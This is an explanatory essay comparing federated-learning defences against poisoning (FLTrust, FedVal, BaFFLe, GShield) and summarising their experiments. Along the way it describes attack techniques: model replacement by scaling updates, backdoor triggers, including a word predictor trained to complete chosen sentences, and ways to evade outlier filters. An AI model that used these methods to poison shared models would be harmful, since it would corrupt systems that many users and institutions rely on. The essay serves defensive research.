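# Using participants' own data to defend federated learning against poisoning

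## How does federated learning work, and how can a participant poison it?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that many separate owners keep to themselves. These owners, called clients, may be phones, hospitals or banks. Each client trains a copy of the shared model on its own data and sends the trained copy to a central server, which combines the copies into a new shared model. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced the method at Google with phones in mind, where the most useful data, such as typed messages and photos, is often private. *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) lists Google's Gboard keyboard, Apple's Siri and credit-risk prediction at WeBank among its applications.

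In federated learning, the server never sees the data a client trains on. A malicious client can therefore poison the shared model by training on false data or altering its own model directly, because the server will mix the result into the model that everyone uses. Some defences have clients test models on their private data before the server accepts them.

### One round of training

The server holds the current global model $G$, which is a long list of numbers called parameters. It picks some clients at random and sends them $G$. Each chosen client makes a few passes over its own data, adjusting the parameters step by step to lower the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's predictions are. The client ends up with a local model $L_i$ and returns it, or returns the update $U_i = L_i - G$, which carries the same information. The server then takes an average:

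$$G' = G + \sum_i \frac{n_i}{n}\, U_i$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of training examples client $i$ has, and $n$ is the total for all clients in the round, so a client with twice as much data gets twice the weight. McMahan and colleagues named this rule federated averaging. Some later systems give each client equal weight and multiply the sum by a constant called the global learning rate. In both cases, $G'$ becomes the new global model and the next round begins.

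Khan and colleagues distinguish two kinds of federated learning system. In cross-device systems, thousands to billions of phones or sensors take part, and the server picks a tiny fraction of them each round. In cross-silo systems, up to about a hundred organisations take part, all of them in every round.

Training also depends heavily on how similar the clients' data are. Suppose ten clients share 1,000 images of handwritten digits. If the images are shuffled and divided evenly, each client gets about ten of every digit, and all ten clients' updates change the model in roughly the same way. This data is IID (independent and identically distributed). If one client instead holds only zeros, the next only ones and so on, the data is non-IID, and each local model drifts towards its owner's digit. McMahan and colleagues note that with IID data, any given model's expected loss on one client's data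 equals its loss on all the clients' data, whereas with non-IID data, the loss on one client's data can be an arbitrarily bad approximation of the overall loss.

Data in real federations is mostly non-IID, because each phone reflects one person's habits. Experimenters commonly imitate this by giving each client half its examples from a single class, or by randomly drawing each client's mix of classes from a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameter sets how uneven the mixes are.

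### What attackers want, and how to measure it

An attacker can poison the training data on the clients it controls, or it can tamper with the training procedure and the finished parameters, which gives it more freedom. An attacker's aims fall into three groups.

Untargeted poisoning tries to make the global model worse at its task overall. In a crude version, the attacker reverses the sign of an honest update and sends the result. Targeted label flipping trains the model to mistake one class for another, for example by relabelling every picture of a fish as a dog, and leaves the other classes alone. A backdoor is narrower still. It makes the model give the attacker's chosen answer when an input contains a particular feature, called the trigger, and behave normally otherwise.

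The trigger can be a pattern of pixels that someone has to add to the image, or an ordinary part of the scene. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) trained an image classifier to label green cars as birds, and a word predictor to complete chosen sentences with a chosen word. Nobody has to alter the input in these cases, so an innocent user can set off the backdoor.

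Kabir, Song and colleagues (2023), in *FLShield*, a paper that proposes one of the defences based on clients' data, give definitions that fit most of the experiments in this field. Main accuracy is the probability that the global model classifies an ordinary input correctly, and untargeted attacks drive it down. For label flipping the usual figures are recall on the source class (how many fish the model still recognises as fish) and the attack success rate (how many it now calls dogs). Backdoor accuracy is

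$$\mathrm{BA} = \Pr\big[\,G(t(x)) = y'\,\big], \quad y \neq y'$$

where $t$ adds the trigger to an input $x$, $y$ is the correct label and $y'$ is the attacker's. A successful backdoor leaves main accuracy high, so main accuracy alone cannot reveal it.

Two further measures describe how well a defence filters updates. The true positive rate is the share of malicious updates that it rejects, and the true negative rate is the share of honest updates that it accepts. If four of ten updates are malicious and the defence rejects three of them plus one honest update, its true positive rate is 75% and its true negative rate is about 83%.

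### How one client can outweigh the rest

Averaging gives each client only a small share of the result, which limits the effect of an update of normal size, but an attacker can overcome this by sending a much larger one. Suppose there are ten clients with equal amounts of data, and one of them is an attacker who wants to move a parameter from 0.50 to 0.80. Training is nearly finished, so the nine honest updates are small and roughly cancel out. If the attacker sends an update of +0.30, the average moves the parameter by 0.03, to 0.53. If the attacker sends +3.00, the average moves it by 0.30, to 0.80.

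Bagdasaryan and colleagues call this model replacement. The attacker trains a backdoored model $X$ and submits

$$\tilde{L} = \gamma\,(X - G) + G$$

with $\gamma$ large enough to undo the averaging. In the example $\gamma$ is 10. When the server weights clients by data, the factor is $n/n_i$, as *Attack of the Tails* (2020) sets out, and so the attacker needs some idea of how much data the others have. It can also find the factor by trial, raising $\gamma$ each round and checking whether the backdoor has taken.

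The main image experiment used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, with 100 clients, of whom the server picked 10 per round. The server gave each update a weight of one hundredth, so the attacker scaled its update by 100. After one malicious client took part in one round, backdoor accuracy jumped to almost 100% and then declined gradually, while main accuracy did not change. Without the scaling, one round of training on poisoned data did not plant the backdoor. Over repeated rounds, an attacker with 1% of the clients did as well by model replacement as one with 20% did by data poisoning.

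A scaled update is conspicuous, and a server can blunt it by capping the size of updates, according to *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019). The paper adds that an attacker can respond by training the backdoor under a size limit, so that the update still fits under the cap after scaling. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) calls model replacement highly effective but less realistic in practical systems. It also describes a slower method in which malicious clients submit backdoored updates over several rounds. More generally, *GuardFed* (2025) cites a proof by Blanchard and colleagues that no linear combination of updates, including any weighted average, can tolerate even one client that sends arbitrary updates.

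### Why the server may be unable to look

The obvious remedy is to inspect each update before averaging, but updates leak information about participants' data. McMahan and colleagues' original paper gives an extreme case. If a text model's input is a plain list of which words occur, the non-zero entries of the gradient (the direction of change that training computes from the data) show exactly which words the user typed.

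For other models an attacker has to work harder, by gradient inversion. It starts with a guess at the client's data, often random noise, and computes the gradient which that guess would have produced. It compares the result with the gradient it observed, adjusts the guess to bring the two closer, and repeats. In symbols it looks for

$$\arg\min_{x,y}\; d\big(\nabla \mathcal{L}(x,y),\ \nabla \mathcal{L}(x^*,y^*)\big)$$

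where $(x^*, y^*)$ is the client's real example, $\nabla \mathcal{L}$ is the gradient of the loss and $d$ measures distance. If the search succeeds, the guess has turned into something close to the client's private image.

Researchers disagree about how often attackers can reconstruct a client's data from its update outside the laboratory. In *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025) tested modern image classifiers and object detectors against a server that follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can. They judged reconstruction improbable in up-to-date configurations, even when the update came from a single image. That conclusion does not cover servers that tamper with the model or attackers who already have a good statistical picture of the client's data, and they leave open whether it applies to other kinds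 of data. Meanwhile, *SPEAR++* (2025), an attack that exploits the mathematics of particular network layers, handles batches ten times larger than its predecessor could.

The worry has practical consequences whichever side is right. Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers trained a model to predict readmission after heart failure. The national privacy authority concluded that the local models might expose patient information through gradient inversion, and the project ended without an extension. The Swedish position has since become more favourable to federated learning.

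Secure aggregation, the standard protection, is a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the combined update. In a toy version, two clients agree on a secret random number. One adds it to its update and the other subtracts it, so each message looks like noise but the sum is correct. However, Bagdasaryan and colleagues point out that secure aggregation makes their attack easier, because the server can neither notice an abnormal update nor trace it to its sender. Andreina, Marson and colleagues (2020), in *BaFFLe*, conclude that under this protocol the server cannot stop a malicious client from submitting a poisoned update, and that the realistic goal is to detect the damage in the combined model afterwards.

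### Defences that compare updates with one another

Many defences give up secure aggregation so that the server can see every update and look for outliers. The simplest replace the average with a statistic that extreme values cannot shift far. If five clients send 0.10, 0.12, 0.15, 0.20 and 50 for one parameter, the mean is about 10 and the median is 0.15. The trimmed mean drops the largest and smallest values before averaging. Krum compares whole updates. It adds up the squared distances from each update to its nearest neighbours and keeps only the update with the lowest total. Norm clipping shrinks any update longer than a set limit. FLAME groups updates by the angle between them, keeps the main group, clips its updates to the median length and adds random noise.

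All of this assumes that honest updates resemble one another. In *SoK*, a survey and benchmark of attacks and defences, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) list Krum, the median and the trimmed mean as assuming IID data, although they credit norm clipping and FLAME with handling both IID and non-IID data. If one of ten hospitals treats only children, its update will differ from the other nine for good reason, and a filter that looks for outliers will discard the one contribution the model could not get elsewhere. Bagdasaryan and colleagues argue that the server should accept such updates by design, since learning from unusual data is the main reason to use federated learning.

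An attacker can keep its malicious update close to the honest ones. In the MinMax attack, as Zhang and colleagues describe it, the update goes as far in a harmful direction as it can while its distance from every honest update stays below the largest distance between any two honest ones. This leaves the attacker more room when the honest clients differ more, but it requires knowing the honest updates or estimating them well. Backdoor attackers can use a similar method that requires less knowledge. Bagdasaryan and colleagues added a penalty for looking abnormal to the attacker's training objective, so that the model learned the backdoor and how to appear normal at the same time. They also found that Krum could make their attack stronger, which makes sense because Krum uses only one client's update in each round.

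Comparing updates still catches some attacks. In tests by Kabir and colleagues on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, with 40% of clients malicious, FLAME cut the accuracy of a backdoor split among several attackers from 56% to 6%. It barely helped against label flipping, where recall on the attacked class was 37% with no defence, 42% with FLAME and 82% when the experimenters removed every malicious update by hand. Kabir and colleagues were promoting a rival system, but their explanation that FLAME's clustering step could not separate malicious updates from honest ones is plausible.

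A recent design tries to rescue the approach by learning what normal looks like. Sameera, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2025), in *GShield*, have the server take the last layer of each client's gradient and compute how closely the clients' directions agree. During the first rounds it splits the clients into two clusters, treats the denser one as honest, and records the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the similarity scores there. Afterwards it accepts client $i$ only if

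$$\frac{|\mathrm{sim}_i - \mu|}{\sigma} \le z_\alpha$$

for a fixed threshold $z_\alpha$. They tested it on non-IID data with 50 clients, of whom 5% to 25% flipped labels. On a network-traffic dataset, CIC-Darknet2020, with a quarter of the clients malicious and five opening rounds, GShield kept recall on the attacked class at 77% while Krum, the median, the trimmed mean and FLAME all fell below 1%. On Fashion-MNIST in the same setting the gap was much smaller, 92% against 81% to 89%.

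These results call for some caution. The first 5, 10 or 15 rounds must be free of attackers, which is a strong assumption for a system open to strangers. The claimed improvement of "43% to 65%" matches the percentage-point differences in a single row of the results, for CIC-Darknet2020 with 5% malicious clients. The rival defences did far worse in that row than they did with twice as many attackers, which suggests the results are quite noisy. Sameera and colleagues tested only label flipping and left backdoors, model replacement, and colluding or adaptive attackers to future work. An attacker who knows the rule could aim for a similarity score near $\mu$, because any update with such a score is accepted, whatever it does to the model. Narrow testing is common in this field. Khan and colleagues surveyed 50 defence papers and found that around 30% used only MNIST, an easy dataset of handwritten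 digits on which models resist poisoning anyway, and that 40% used simplistic attacks.

The alternative is to run the model on data and see what it gets wrong. *GuardFed* describes defences of this kind as recent and more resilient than the statistical methods. An unusual but honest update can then pass if it performs well, while a malicious one has to produce correct outputs as well as look ordinary. Such a test needs labelled examples that represent the clients' data. The clients have plenty of these, but the server often has none. Andreina and colleagues add that an attacker does not know what the clients' private datasets contain, which makes it harder to tune a poisoned model to pass the test. If the clients test only the combined model, the server can keep using secure aggregation.

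## Why not check models against clean data held by the server?

A server with no labelled examples could collect some. In *FLTrust*, Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020) argue that defences which compare updates with one another fail because they have no root of trust, which means that any client could be malicious as far as the server knows. They propose a root dataset, a clean set of about 100 examples that the server gathers and labels itself. Later work measures how well each client's model performs on such examples. Both approaches work well in their designers' experiments, and the dispute is mostly about whether a real server could get suitable data.

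### FLTrust: trusting updates that point the same way

In each round the server does what a client does. It starts from the global model $G$, trains on the root dataset and obtains an update of its own, $U_0$. It then measures the angle between $U_0$ and each client's update $U_i$ by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two updates point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. Negative values become zero, and the result is the client's trust score:

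$$T_i = \max\!\left(0,\ \frac{\langle U_i, U_0\rangle}{\lVert U_i\rVert\,\lVert U_0\rVert}\right)$$

Next the server stretches or shrinks every client's update to the length of $U_0$ and averages them, with the trust scores as weights:

$$G' = G + \alpha\,\frac{1}{\sum_j T_j}\sum_i T_i\,\frac{\lVert U_0\rVert}{\lVert U_i\rVert}\,U_i$$

where $\alpha$ is the global learning rate.

Suppose a model has two parameters and the server's own update is (1, 0). Two honest clients send (0.8, 0.6) and (1.2, −0.9), and two attackers send (−10, 0) and (6, 8). A plain average gives about (−0.5, 1.9), which moves the first parameter the wrong way. FLTrust gives the four updates trust scores of 0.8, 0.8, 0 and 0.6, scales them all to length 1 and gets about (0.75, 0.22). The second attacker keeps some influence because its update partly agrees with the server's, but sending a longer update doesn't increase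 that influence.

Cao and colleagues removed these steps one at a time in tests on MNIST, with the data spread unevenly over 100 clients, 20 of them malicious. The full method misclassified 5% or 6% of test digits under every attack. When the server counted negative scores, the error was 28% with no attacker present and at least 90% under attack. Without the rescaling, a scaled-up backdoor update raised the error to 94%. A model trained on the root dataset alone misclassified 21% of the digits, so the clients' updates improved accuracy considerably.

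In tests on six datasets, FLTrust's error under untargeted attacks was at most four percentage points higher than that of plain averaging with no attackers, and scaled backdoors succeeded at most 3% of the time. The strongest attacker tested knew the defence and every update, including the server's. FLTrust still worked when 40% to 60% of the clients were malicious, depending on the dataset. The median and the trimmed mean, by contrast, need an honest majority. Decouchant, Picek and colleagues count FLTrust among the few systems that don't need one, but add that it can be used only where the server has an auxiliary dataset.

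A proof also bounds how far attackers can push the final model from the best one, however many attackers there are. It assumes a bowl-shaped (strongly convex) loss, which neural networks do not have. It also assumes that the root dataset and every client's data come from the same distribution, which critics of server-held data doubt.

### FedVal: scoring models on the server's examples

An update can point in roughly the right direction and still do damage. Valadi, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *FedVal*, have the server run each client's model on labelled examples and look at the loss for each class separately. Write $L_{k,i}$ for the loss of client $i$'s model on class $k$, $\bar L_k$ for the average of that loss over the clients, $\bar L$ for the average over all classes, and $M_k$ for the typical deviation from the average. The client's score is

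$$S_i = \sum_k \left[\max\!\left(1, \left(\frac{\bar L_k}{\bar L}\right)^{s_2}\right) \frac{s_1(\bar L_k - L_{k,i})}{M_k} + C s_1\right]$$

and the server uses the scores as weights when it averages the updates.

In the experiments, $s_1$ and $C$ were both 3. A client of average quality gets 9 points for a class, one whose loss is one deviation lower gets 12, and one whose loss is three deviations higher gets 0. The factor with $s_2$ gives more weight to classes on which the models do badly. If the loss on one class is twice the overall average and $s_2$ is 3, differences on that class count eight times as much. Each round, the server tries five values of $s_2$ and keeps the one that gives the lowest loss on its examples.

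This weighting favours clients whose models have learned something the others have not. Valadi and colleagues removed two of the ten CIFAR-10 classes from 70% of the clients. Under most aggregation rules, the global model's accuracy on those two classes was close to zero, while FedVal recovered it. On a dataset of handwritten characters from 3,597 writers, accuracy on lower-case letters, which are rarer than digits, was 32% with plain averaging and 53% with FedVal. FedVal also kept learning when 80% of the clients were malicious.

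When clients are scored against the average, a malicious client with an enormous loss can raise that average so that its accomplices' milder poisoned models look good by comparison. Valadi and colleagues acknowledge this weakness but think it mostly irrelevant to classification, where they say the loss has an inherent limit. That reply seems a little hasty, because cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, has no upper limit in principle.

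### An attack on a single class

In the comparison by Kabir and colleagues, 40% of the clients were malicious. They relabelled one class as another: coats as shirts in Fashion-MNIST, fives as threes in E-MNIST (handwritten characters), cars as trucks in CIFAR-10, and, in a set of loan records, loans in good standing as written off. The table gives the attack success rate, and backdoor accuracy for a backdoor split among several attackers.

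| Attack and dataset | No defence | FLTrust | All malicious updates removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label flipping, Fashion-MNIST | 35.97% | 20.95% | 6.4% |
| Label flipping, E-MNIST | 34.46% | 0.69% | 0.2% |
| Label flipping, CIFAR-10 | 42.08% | 35.26% | 4.46% |
| Label flipping, loan records | 52.13% | 7.22% | 3.98% |
| Backdoor, Fashion-MNIST | 56.15% | 6.5% | 3.03% |
| Backdoor, CIFAR-10 | 66.27% | 20.15% | 2.75% |

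FLTrust nearly eliminated the attack on E-MNIST but barely reduced the one on CIFAR-10. It did much better against an untargeted attack, where main accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 80% with FLTrust and 15% with no defence.

Kabir and colleagues attribute the weak results to FLTrust's design, which was meant mainly for untargeted attacks. The original experiments fit that explanation. When Cao and colleagues tested label flipping, their attackers changed every label (0 to 9, 1 to 8 and so on), which would corrupt the whole update. An attacker who relabels only coats still trains on correct labels for the other nine classes, so most of its update may well agree with the server's. Kabir and colleagues also wrote their own version of FLTrust for the comparison, which is a reason for some caution about the exact figures.

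Even at face value, these figures are stronger evidence against comparing directions than against using server-held data. FedVal evaluates each class separately, and it reduced the success of an attack that relabelled horses as deer almost to the level seen with no attacker, both when 10% of clients were malicious and when 20% were. (Valadi and colleagues call this attack a backdoor, but it has no trigger, so it is label flipping in the sense used here.) Kabir and colleagues did not include FedVal in their comparison. Valadi and colleagues criticise FLTrust, citing attacks that alter only a few important parameters, but they did not test it against FedVal either.

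### Can the server get the data?

Kabir and colleagues say that assuming the server has clean data is often impractical, especially where privacy matters, and conflicts with the fundamentals of federated learning. A defence that begins with a central dataset does seem to defeat the method's purpose, which is to train a model without gathering data in one place.

Cao and colleagues reply that the dataset is tiny. On MNIST, 100 root examples were enough, and using 500 improved the results only slightly. Valadi and colleagues used a different approach and found that similarly few examples were enough on CIFAR-10. One example per class stopped an untargeted attack, and about 75 in all stopped the horse-to-deer attack. They recommend ten per class. An operator can often produce that many itself. Cao and colleagues point out that Google had employees type on Gboard to create such a dataset for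 next-word prediction, and that a company can hire people to label digits.

Checking models against clean data held by the server is a good option for keyboard prediction and digit recognition, where anyone can make an example and see the right label. It is a much weaker option for predicting readmission after heart failure or default on a loan, because employees can't produce those examples themselves and the labels depend on what later happened to real people. Even then, the server's operator may be able to collect data from a hundred consenting patients, if not a hundred thousand, so calling the approach impractical in general is too strong. The number of examples needed also grows with the number of classes. At ten per class, a classifier with 1,000 classes would need 10,000.

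The examples must also be clean. Cao and colleagues concede that FLTrust may fail if someone poisons the root dataset, which could happen if the server takes it from the internet or if an insider tampers with it. They again advise having employees make the dataset.

### Does a small set represent the clients?

In most of their experiments, Cao and colleagues drew the server's root dataset at random from the clients' pooled training data, then removed those examples from the clients. This guarantees a representative sample, but no real server could do it. Kabir and colleagues object that data a server collects itself may not reflect the diversity of the clients' data.

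Cao and colleagues examined one kind of mismatch by drawing a growing share of the 100 root examples from a single class and the rest evenly from the others. The table shows the highest error rate under any of their attacks when 20% of the clients were malicious. All three datasets have ten classes, so an error rate of 90% is no better than guessing.

| Share of the root dataset from one class | MNIST, uneven clients | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
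|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (balanced) | 6% | 14% | 20% |
| 20% | 7% | 14% | 20% |
| 40% | 8% | 16% | 27% |
| 60% | 13% | 90% | 68% |
| 80% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

FLTrust tolerates bias in the server's data up to about 40%, then fails abruptly. At 80%, the CIFAR-10 model was useless even with no attacker, so the defence itself had stopped it from learning.

When one class makes up 40% of the data, between six and seven examples remain for each of the other classes. At 60%, about four remain, and at 80%, about two. The collapse may therefore be due as much to having too few examples of the other classes as to having too many of one. If so, an operator that knows its classes can easily avoid the problem by collecting a few examples of each.

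The experiment varied only the proportions of the classes. It did not cover root examples that look different from the clients' examples of the same class, such as scans from another make of machine, or typing by adult employees when the clients are teenagers. It also assumed that the server knows which classes exist. Suppose one hospital's patients have a condition that is missing from the root dataset. The part of the hospital's update that reflects this condition has no counterpart in the server's own update, so it would not raise the hospital's score under FLTrust. It would not raise the score under FedVal either, and that score would fall if the hospital's model did slightly worse on everything else.

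FedVal's results with rare letters show that a balanced dataset held by the server can serve a minority better than plain averaging does. But the server had examples of those letters. The objection to using server data is strongest for groups the operator does not know about.

### What happens when the clients' data change?

A dataset that represents the clients this year may not do so next year. *SLVR* (Choi, Rachuri and colleagues, 2025), which proposes testing updates on clients' data under encryption, gives the example of a hospital whose patients change with the local population, a disease outbreak or a new treatment programme. Hospitals from regions with different patients may also join later.

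The researchers simulated both cases. Training began with 100 clients holding MNIST digits, and the server kept a fixed set of MNIST examples throughout. At intervals of 100 or 250 rounds, either 20 clients switched to SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, or 20 new clients with SVHN data joined. The researchers then measured accuracy on MNIST and SVHN digits together.

Two of the rules that relied on the fixed dataset rejected every update from the 20 SVHN clients, which were honest and held new data that the model needed. One rule accepts an update only if its length is below a limit that the server calculates from a reference update, computed on its own examples. The other accepts an update only if it lies within a certain distance of that reference update. Training on SVHN's photographs produced much longer updates than training on handwritten digits, so all of these clients'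 updates fell outside both limits.

A third rule in the same experiment complicates this evidence that server-held data go stale. It uses no server data and sets its limit from the median length of the clients' own updates. Choi and colleagues report that it struggled in the same way, because the SVHN updates tended to be longer than the median. A limit on size can therefore shut out new clients whether or not the server's data are out of date. Choi and colleagues' own system adapted well, but to isolate the effect of testing on clients' data, they had switched off its size limit, the component that blocked the new clients under the other rules.

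These studies did not test FLTrust or FedVal. Choi and colleagues included a rule based on cosine similarity, which they credit partly to Cao and colleagues, but it compares each update with the previous change to the global model and lacks FLTrust's rescaling. FLTrust ignores the length of an update, so it would not fail for the same reason. However, it would still compare updates learned from photographs with a direction learned from pencil strokes, and these studies did not measure how much trust the new clients would receive. The shift was also abrupt, while a real federation would often drift more slowly.

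An operator can refresh its dataset, and for Gboard this seems easy, since employees' recent typing includes current slang. In other applications, the operator first has to notice that the clients' data have changed, which is hard when it cannot see them. Testing on clients' data avoids this problem, because the test data change as the clients' data do.

### Whose data set the standard?

Checking against server-held data also lets one party's sample determine how much everyone else's contributions count. FLTrust gives an update more weight the more it resembles what the server would have learned from its own data alone. In FedVal, the operator also chooses what the score measures. In one experiment on census income data, Valadi and colleagues added a term to the score for how well the model recognised high earners in each demographic group, and raised that measure for under-represented groups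 from 19% to 50%. Most people would welcome that result, but the operator could as easily have chosen other groups or none.

Whoever supplies the reference examples pulls the shared model towards its own cases. This hardly matters for a phone maker, which already decides what its keyboard is for. It matters more among competing banks, or among hospitals with different patients. Cao and colleagues found a reason to limit even an honest server's influence. When they added the server's own update to the average with full trust, an attack tailored to the defence raised the error on unevenly distributed MNIST to 94%, compared with 6% when they used the server's update only as a reference. They suggest that future systems could combine several reference datasets with different levels of trust. If each member of a consortium supplied one, the method would be close to testing on participants' data,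 and would again depend on the members' honesty.

Checking models against server-held data is therefore a good choice when the operator can make and label its own examples, knows which classes and groups the model must serve, and has reason to fear that fake clients may outnumber real ones. Kabir and colleagues and Choi and colleagues have a stronger case where the labels come from private events in people's lives, or where the clients' data vary in ways the operator cannot list. Even when server-held data is a good choice, using it weakens privacy, because the server has to give up ordinary secure aggregation.

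### Testing without collected examples

A server can also test models on synthetic inputs, which it can generate at any time without collecting private examples. *FedDefender* (2023) runs the clients' models on a synthetic input and looks for differences in how they respond, a technique that software engineers call differential testing.

A synthetic input has no correct label, so the server can see that one model responds differently from the rest, but not whether its answer is wrong. *FedDefender* therefore does not rely on comparing predicted labels. Real data from an unrelated public collection would have the same drawback if their labels did not match the task. Without correct labels, the server is again looking for clients that differ from the rest, with the same risk to honest clients with unusual data.

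## What happens when clients vote on the combined model?

Clients hold labelled examples that the server lacks, so the server can send them the new global model to check. BaFFLe, Andreina and colleagues' defence, does this in every round. After combining the updates, the server picks clients at random as validators (ten in the experiments) and sends them the new model along with a series of recently accepted ones. Each validator tests the new model on its own data and votes "clean" or "poisoned". If enough of them vote "poisoned", the server returns to the previous model.

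The main advantage of voting on the combined model is that secure aggregation still works, because nobody has to inspect individual clients' updates. The drawback is that when the vote reveals a problem, the server can't identify who caused it, so it has to throw away the honest clients' work along with the attacker's.

### How a validator tests the model

BaFFLe checks errors class by class because overall accuracy does not reveal a backdoor. Andreina and colleagues expect that once the model is fairly good, honest training will change these errors only slightly from one round to the next, while a new backdoor will disturb the errors in one or a few classes as a side effect.

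The validator runs the new model and the stored models on its own labelled data $D$. For every class $y$ it counts two kinds of mistake: examples of $y$ that the model gives some other label, and examples of other classes that the model labels $y$. It expresses each as a share of $D$. For each model $f$ and its successor $f'$, it then works out how much both shares changed:

$$v^s_y = \mathrm{err}_D(f)^{y\to *} - \mathrm{err}_D(f')^{y\to *}, \qquad v^t_y = \mathrm{err}_D(f)^{*\to y} - \mathrm{err}_D(f')^{*\to y}$$

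Suppose a validator has 100 images. The previous model mislabelled two cars and wrongly called one image a bird, while the new model mislabels five cars and wrongly calls four images birds. The entry for mislabelled cars is 0.02 − 0.05 = −0.03, and the entry for images wrongly called birds is 0.01 − 0.04 = −0.03. With ten classes, each step from one model to the next gives two such numbers for each class, 20 in total, which the validator treats as a point in 20-dimensional space.

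The validator now has one point for the newest step and $\ell$ points for the earlier ones, where $\ell$ is the length of the window. It checks whether the newest point is an outlier with a standard measure called the local outlier factor, which compares how far a point lies from its $k$ nearest neighbours with how far those neighbours lie from their own. A factor near 1 means the point is not an outlier. If the earlier points typically lie 0.01 from their neighbours and the new point lies 0.04 from its own, the factor is roughly 4.

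BaFFLe sets $k$ to half the window. The validator also computes the factor for the most recent quarter of the accepted models and takes the average as its threshold $\tau$. It votes to reject if

$$\phi_{\text{new}} > \tau$$

where $\phi_{\text{new}}$ is the factor of the newest point. With a window of 20, the validator therefore uses ten neighbours and averages five earlier factors.

This is a low threshold, because an honest model can easily be a little more unusual than the recent average. One validator's verdict is also noisy. In an earlier version of the defence, each client had 100 test images, about ten per class, so a single image could change a class's error rate by ten percentage points. BaFFLe relies on the vote to cancel out these mistakes.

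### Why early models can serve as a reference

The test only makes sense if the models in the window are clean. BaFFLe's validators take the early models as examples of normal behaviour, judge the next model against them, and add it to the window if the server accepts it. An attacker who poisons the first rounds might therefore seem able to corrupt every later round.

Andreina and colleagues reply that early backdoors do not last because the model changes so much in each round early in training. To check this, they trained models from scratch and let an attacker poison rounds 100 and 300 while the defence was off. On CIFAR-10, backdoor accuracy fell sharply within a round each time. On FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, it faded less clearly because the model learned more slowly. They switched the defence on at around round 530, and it caught all but one of the ten or so attacks that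 followed.

Helen Möllering, a co-author of BaFFLe, had been more doubtful in her master's thesis, *Thwarting Semantic Backdoor Attacks in Privacy Preserving Federated Learning* (2019), where she developed the earlier version. She argued that starting the checks late is unrealistic, because an operator can hardly guarantee that a long run of unchecked rounds was clean. Her checks began in round 3. She also found that backdoors stayed accurate for relatively long when clients' data were unevenly distributed and an attacker struck every tenth round.

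The later experiment resolves only part of this concern. The last unguarded attack came about 200 rounds before the defence started, so the window contained only honest rounds. An attacker who kept poisoning until the defence started would put their own models into the window, and the validators would treat the resulting jumps in error as normal.

If the validators later accept a poisoned model, the next honest update may undo the damage and so change the error rates just as sharply in the other direction. That change could lead the validators to reject the honest update.

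### What the experiments found

The CIFAR-10 experiments had 100 clients and the FEMNIST experiments had 3,550. The server picked ten clients to train in each round, and the mix of classes varied between clients. One attacker used model replacement. On CIFAR-10, the attacker taught the model to label cars in front of a striped background as birds, and none of the validators had pictures of such cars. On FEMNIST, the attacker made the model mislabel an entire class, which is label flipping rather than a backdoor.

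In the main tests, the model had already trained for 10,000 clean rounds and was more than 90% accurate. The attacker struck three times in each run of 50 rounds, and the researchers repeated each run five times. They also varied the length of the window and the server's share of the data, from 10% down to 1% on CIFAR-10, with smaller shares on FEMNIST. The table gives the results when five rejections out of ten were enough to discard a model. The ranges cover the different divisions of the data.

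| Dataset and window | Attacks missed by clients | Honest models rejected by clients | Honest models rejected by the server alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 10 | 0–10% | 0.7–2.1% | 16.4–19.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 20 | 0% | 2.1–2.9% | 11.4–19.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 30 | 20–60% | 0–2.1% | 2.1–16.8% |
| FEMNIST, 10 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| FEMNIST, 20 | 0% | 0% | 0–17.9% |
| FEMNIST, 30 | 0–10% | 0% | 1–22% |

With a window of 20, the clients caught every attack and rejected fewer than 3% of honest models. When the server judged models alone, using 1% of the CIFAR-10 data (about as much as one client held), it wrongly rejected 13.6% of honest models, compared with 2.9% when the ten clients voted. If ten validators made mistakes independently at the server's rate, five or more would wrongly reject the same model in fewer than 1% of rounds. The clients' 2.9% is higher than that, so their mistakes probably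 overlap, or clients with uneven data make more of them.

Detection depends heavily on the length of the window. A window of 10 missed every attack on FEMNIST, and a window of 30 missed up to 60% on CIFAR-10. Andreina and colleagues suggest that the first window was too short, and that the second contained so many small outliers that a new one no longer stood out. In the worst case, adding the server's own vote cut the misses from 60% to 10%. The researchers chose a window of 20 after seeing which attacks each length caught. An operator with a different task would have to guess a good value or find one by staging attacks on its own system.

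Detection on CIFAR-10 also fell when the server required more than seven rejections, because some honest validators missed the attack. On FEMNIST, any threshold from three to nine worked because all the validators spotted the attack, as one would expect when the model gets an entire class wrong. Choosing a threshold is harder when some validators lie.

The 100% figure is therefore less impressive than it looks. Each setting included at most 15 attacks, and a defence that misses one attack in ten would still catch all 15 about a fifth of the time. The evidence on true backdoors comes from one backdoor on one dataset. The attacker in these tests also did not try to evade the vote.

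The earlier version did worse in a more varied test. Möllering trained a smaller model on CIFAR-10 for 3,000 rounds, with an attack in every tenth round, and used three backdoors: cars in front of a striped wall, green cars and cars with racing stripes. Each client added up the changes in its class errors and voted to reject the combined model if the total was too far from its average over the last ten rounds. Three votes were enough to reject the model. Her best version caught about 80% of the poisoned rounds and rejected about 8% of the honest ones, while the model's accuracy stayed at about 78%, as high as without the defence.

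BaFFLe's outlier test may well be better than a simple total, but its model was also more accurate and more stable. Möllering points out that poisoning is easier to hide in a less accurate model, because new correct answers can offset the new mistakes. Together, the two sets of results suggest that voting works best late in training.

Kabir and colleagues make the stronger criticism that BaFFLe, like an earlier defence that used clients as validators, cannot detect targeted attacks that leave overall performance intact. This seems wrong, because BaFFLe examines each class separately to detect such attacks, and it does not fit the results above. Their own experiments did not include BaFFLe.

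### An attacker in every round

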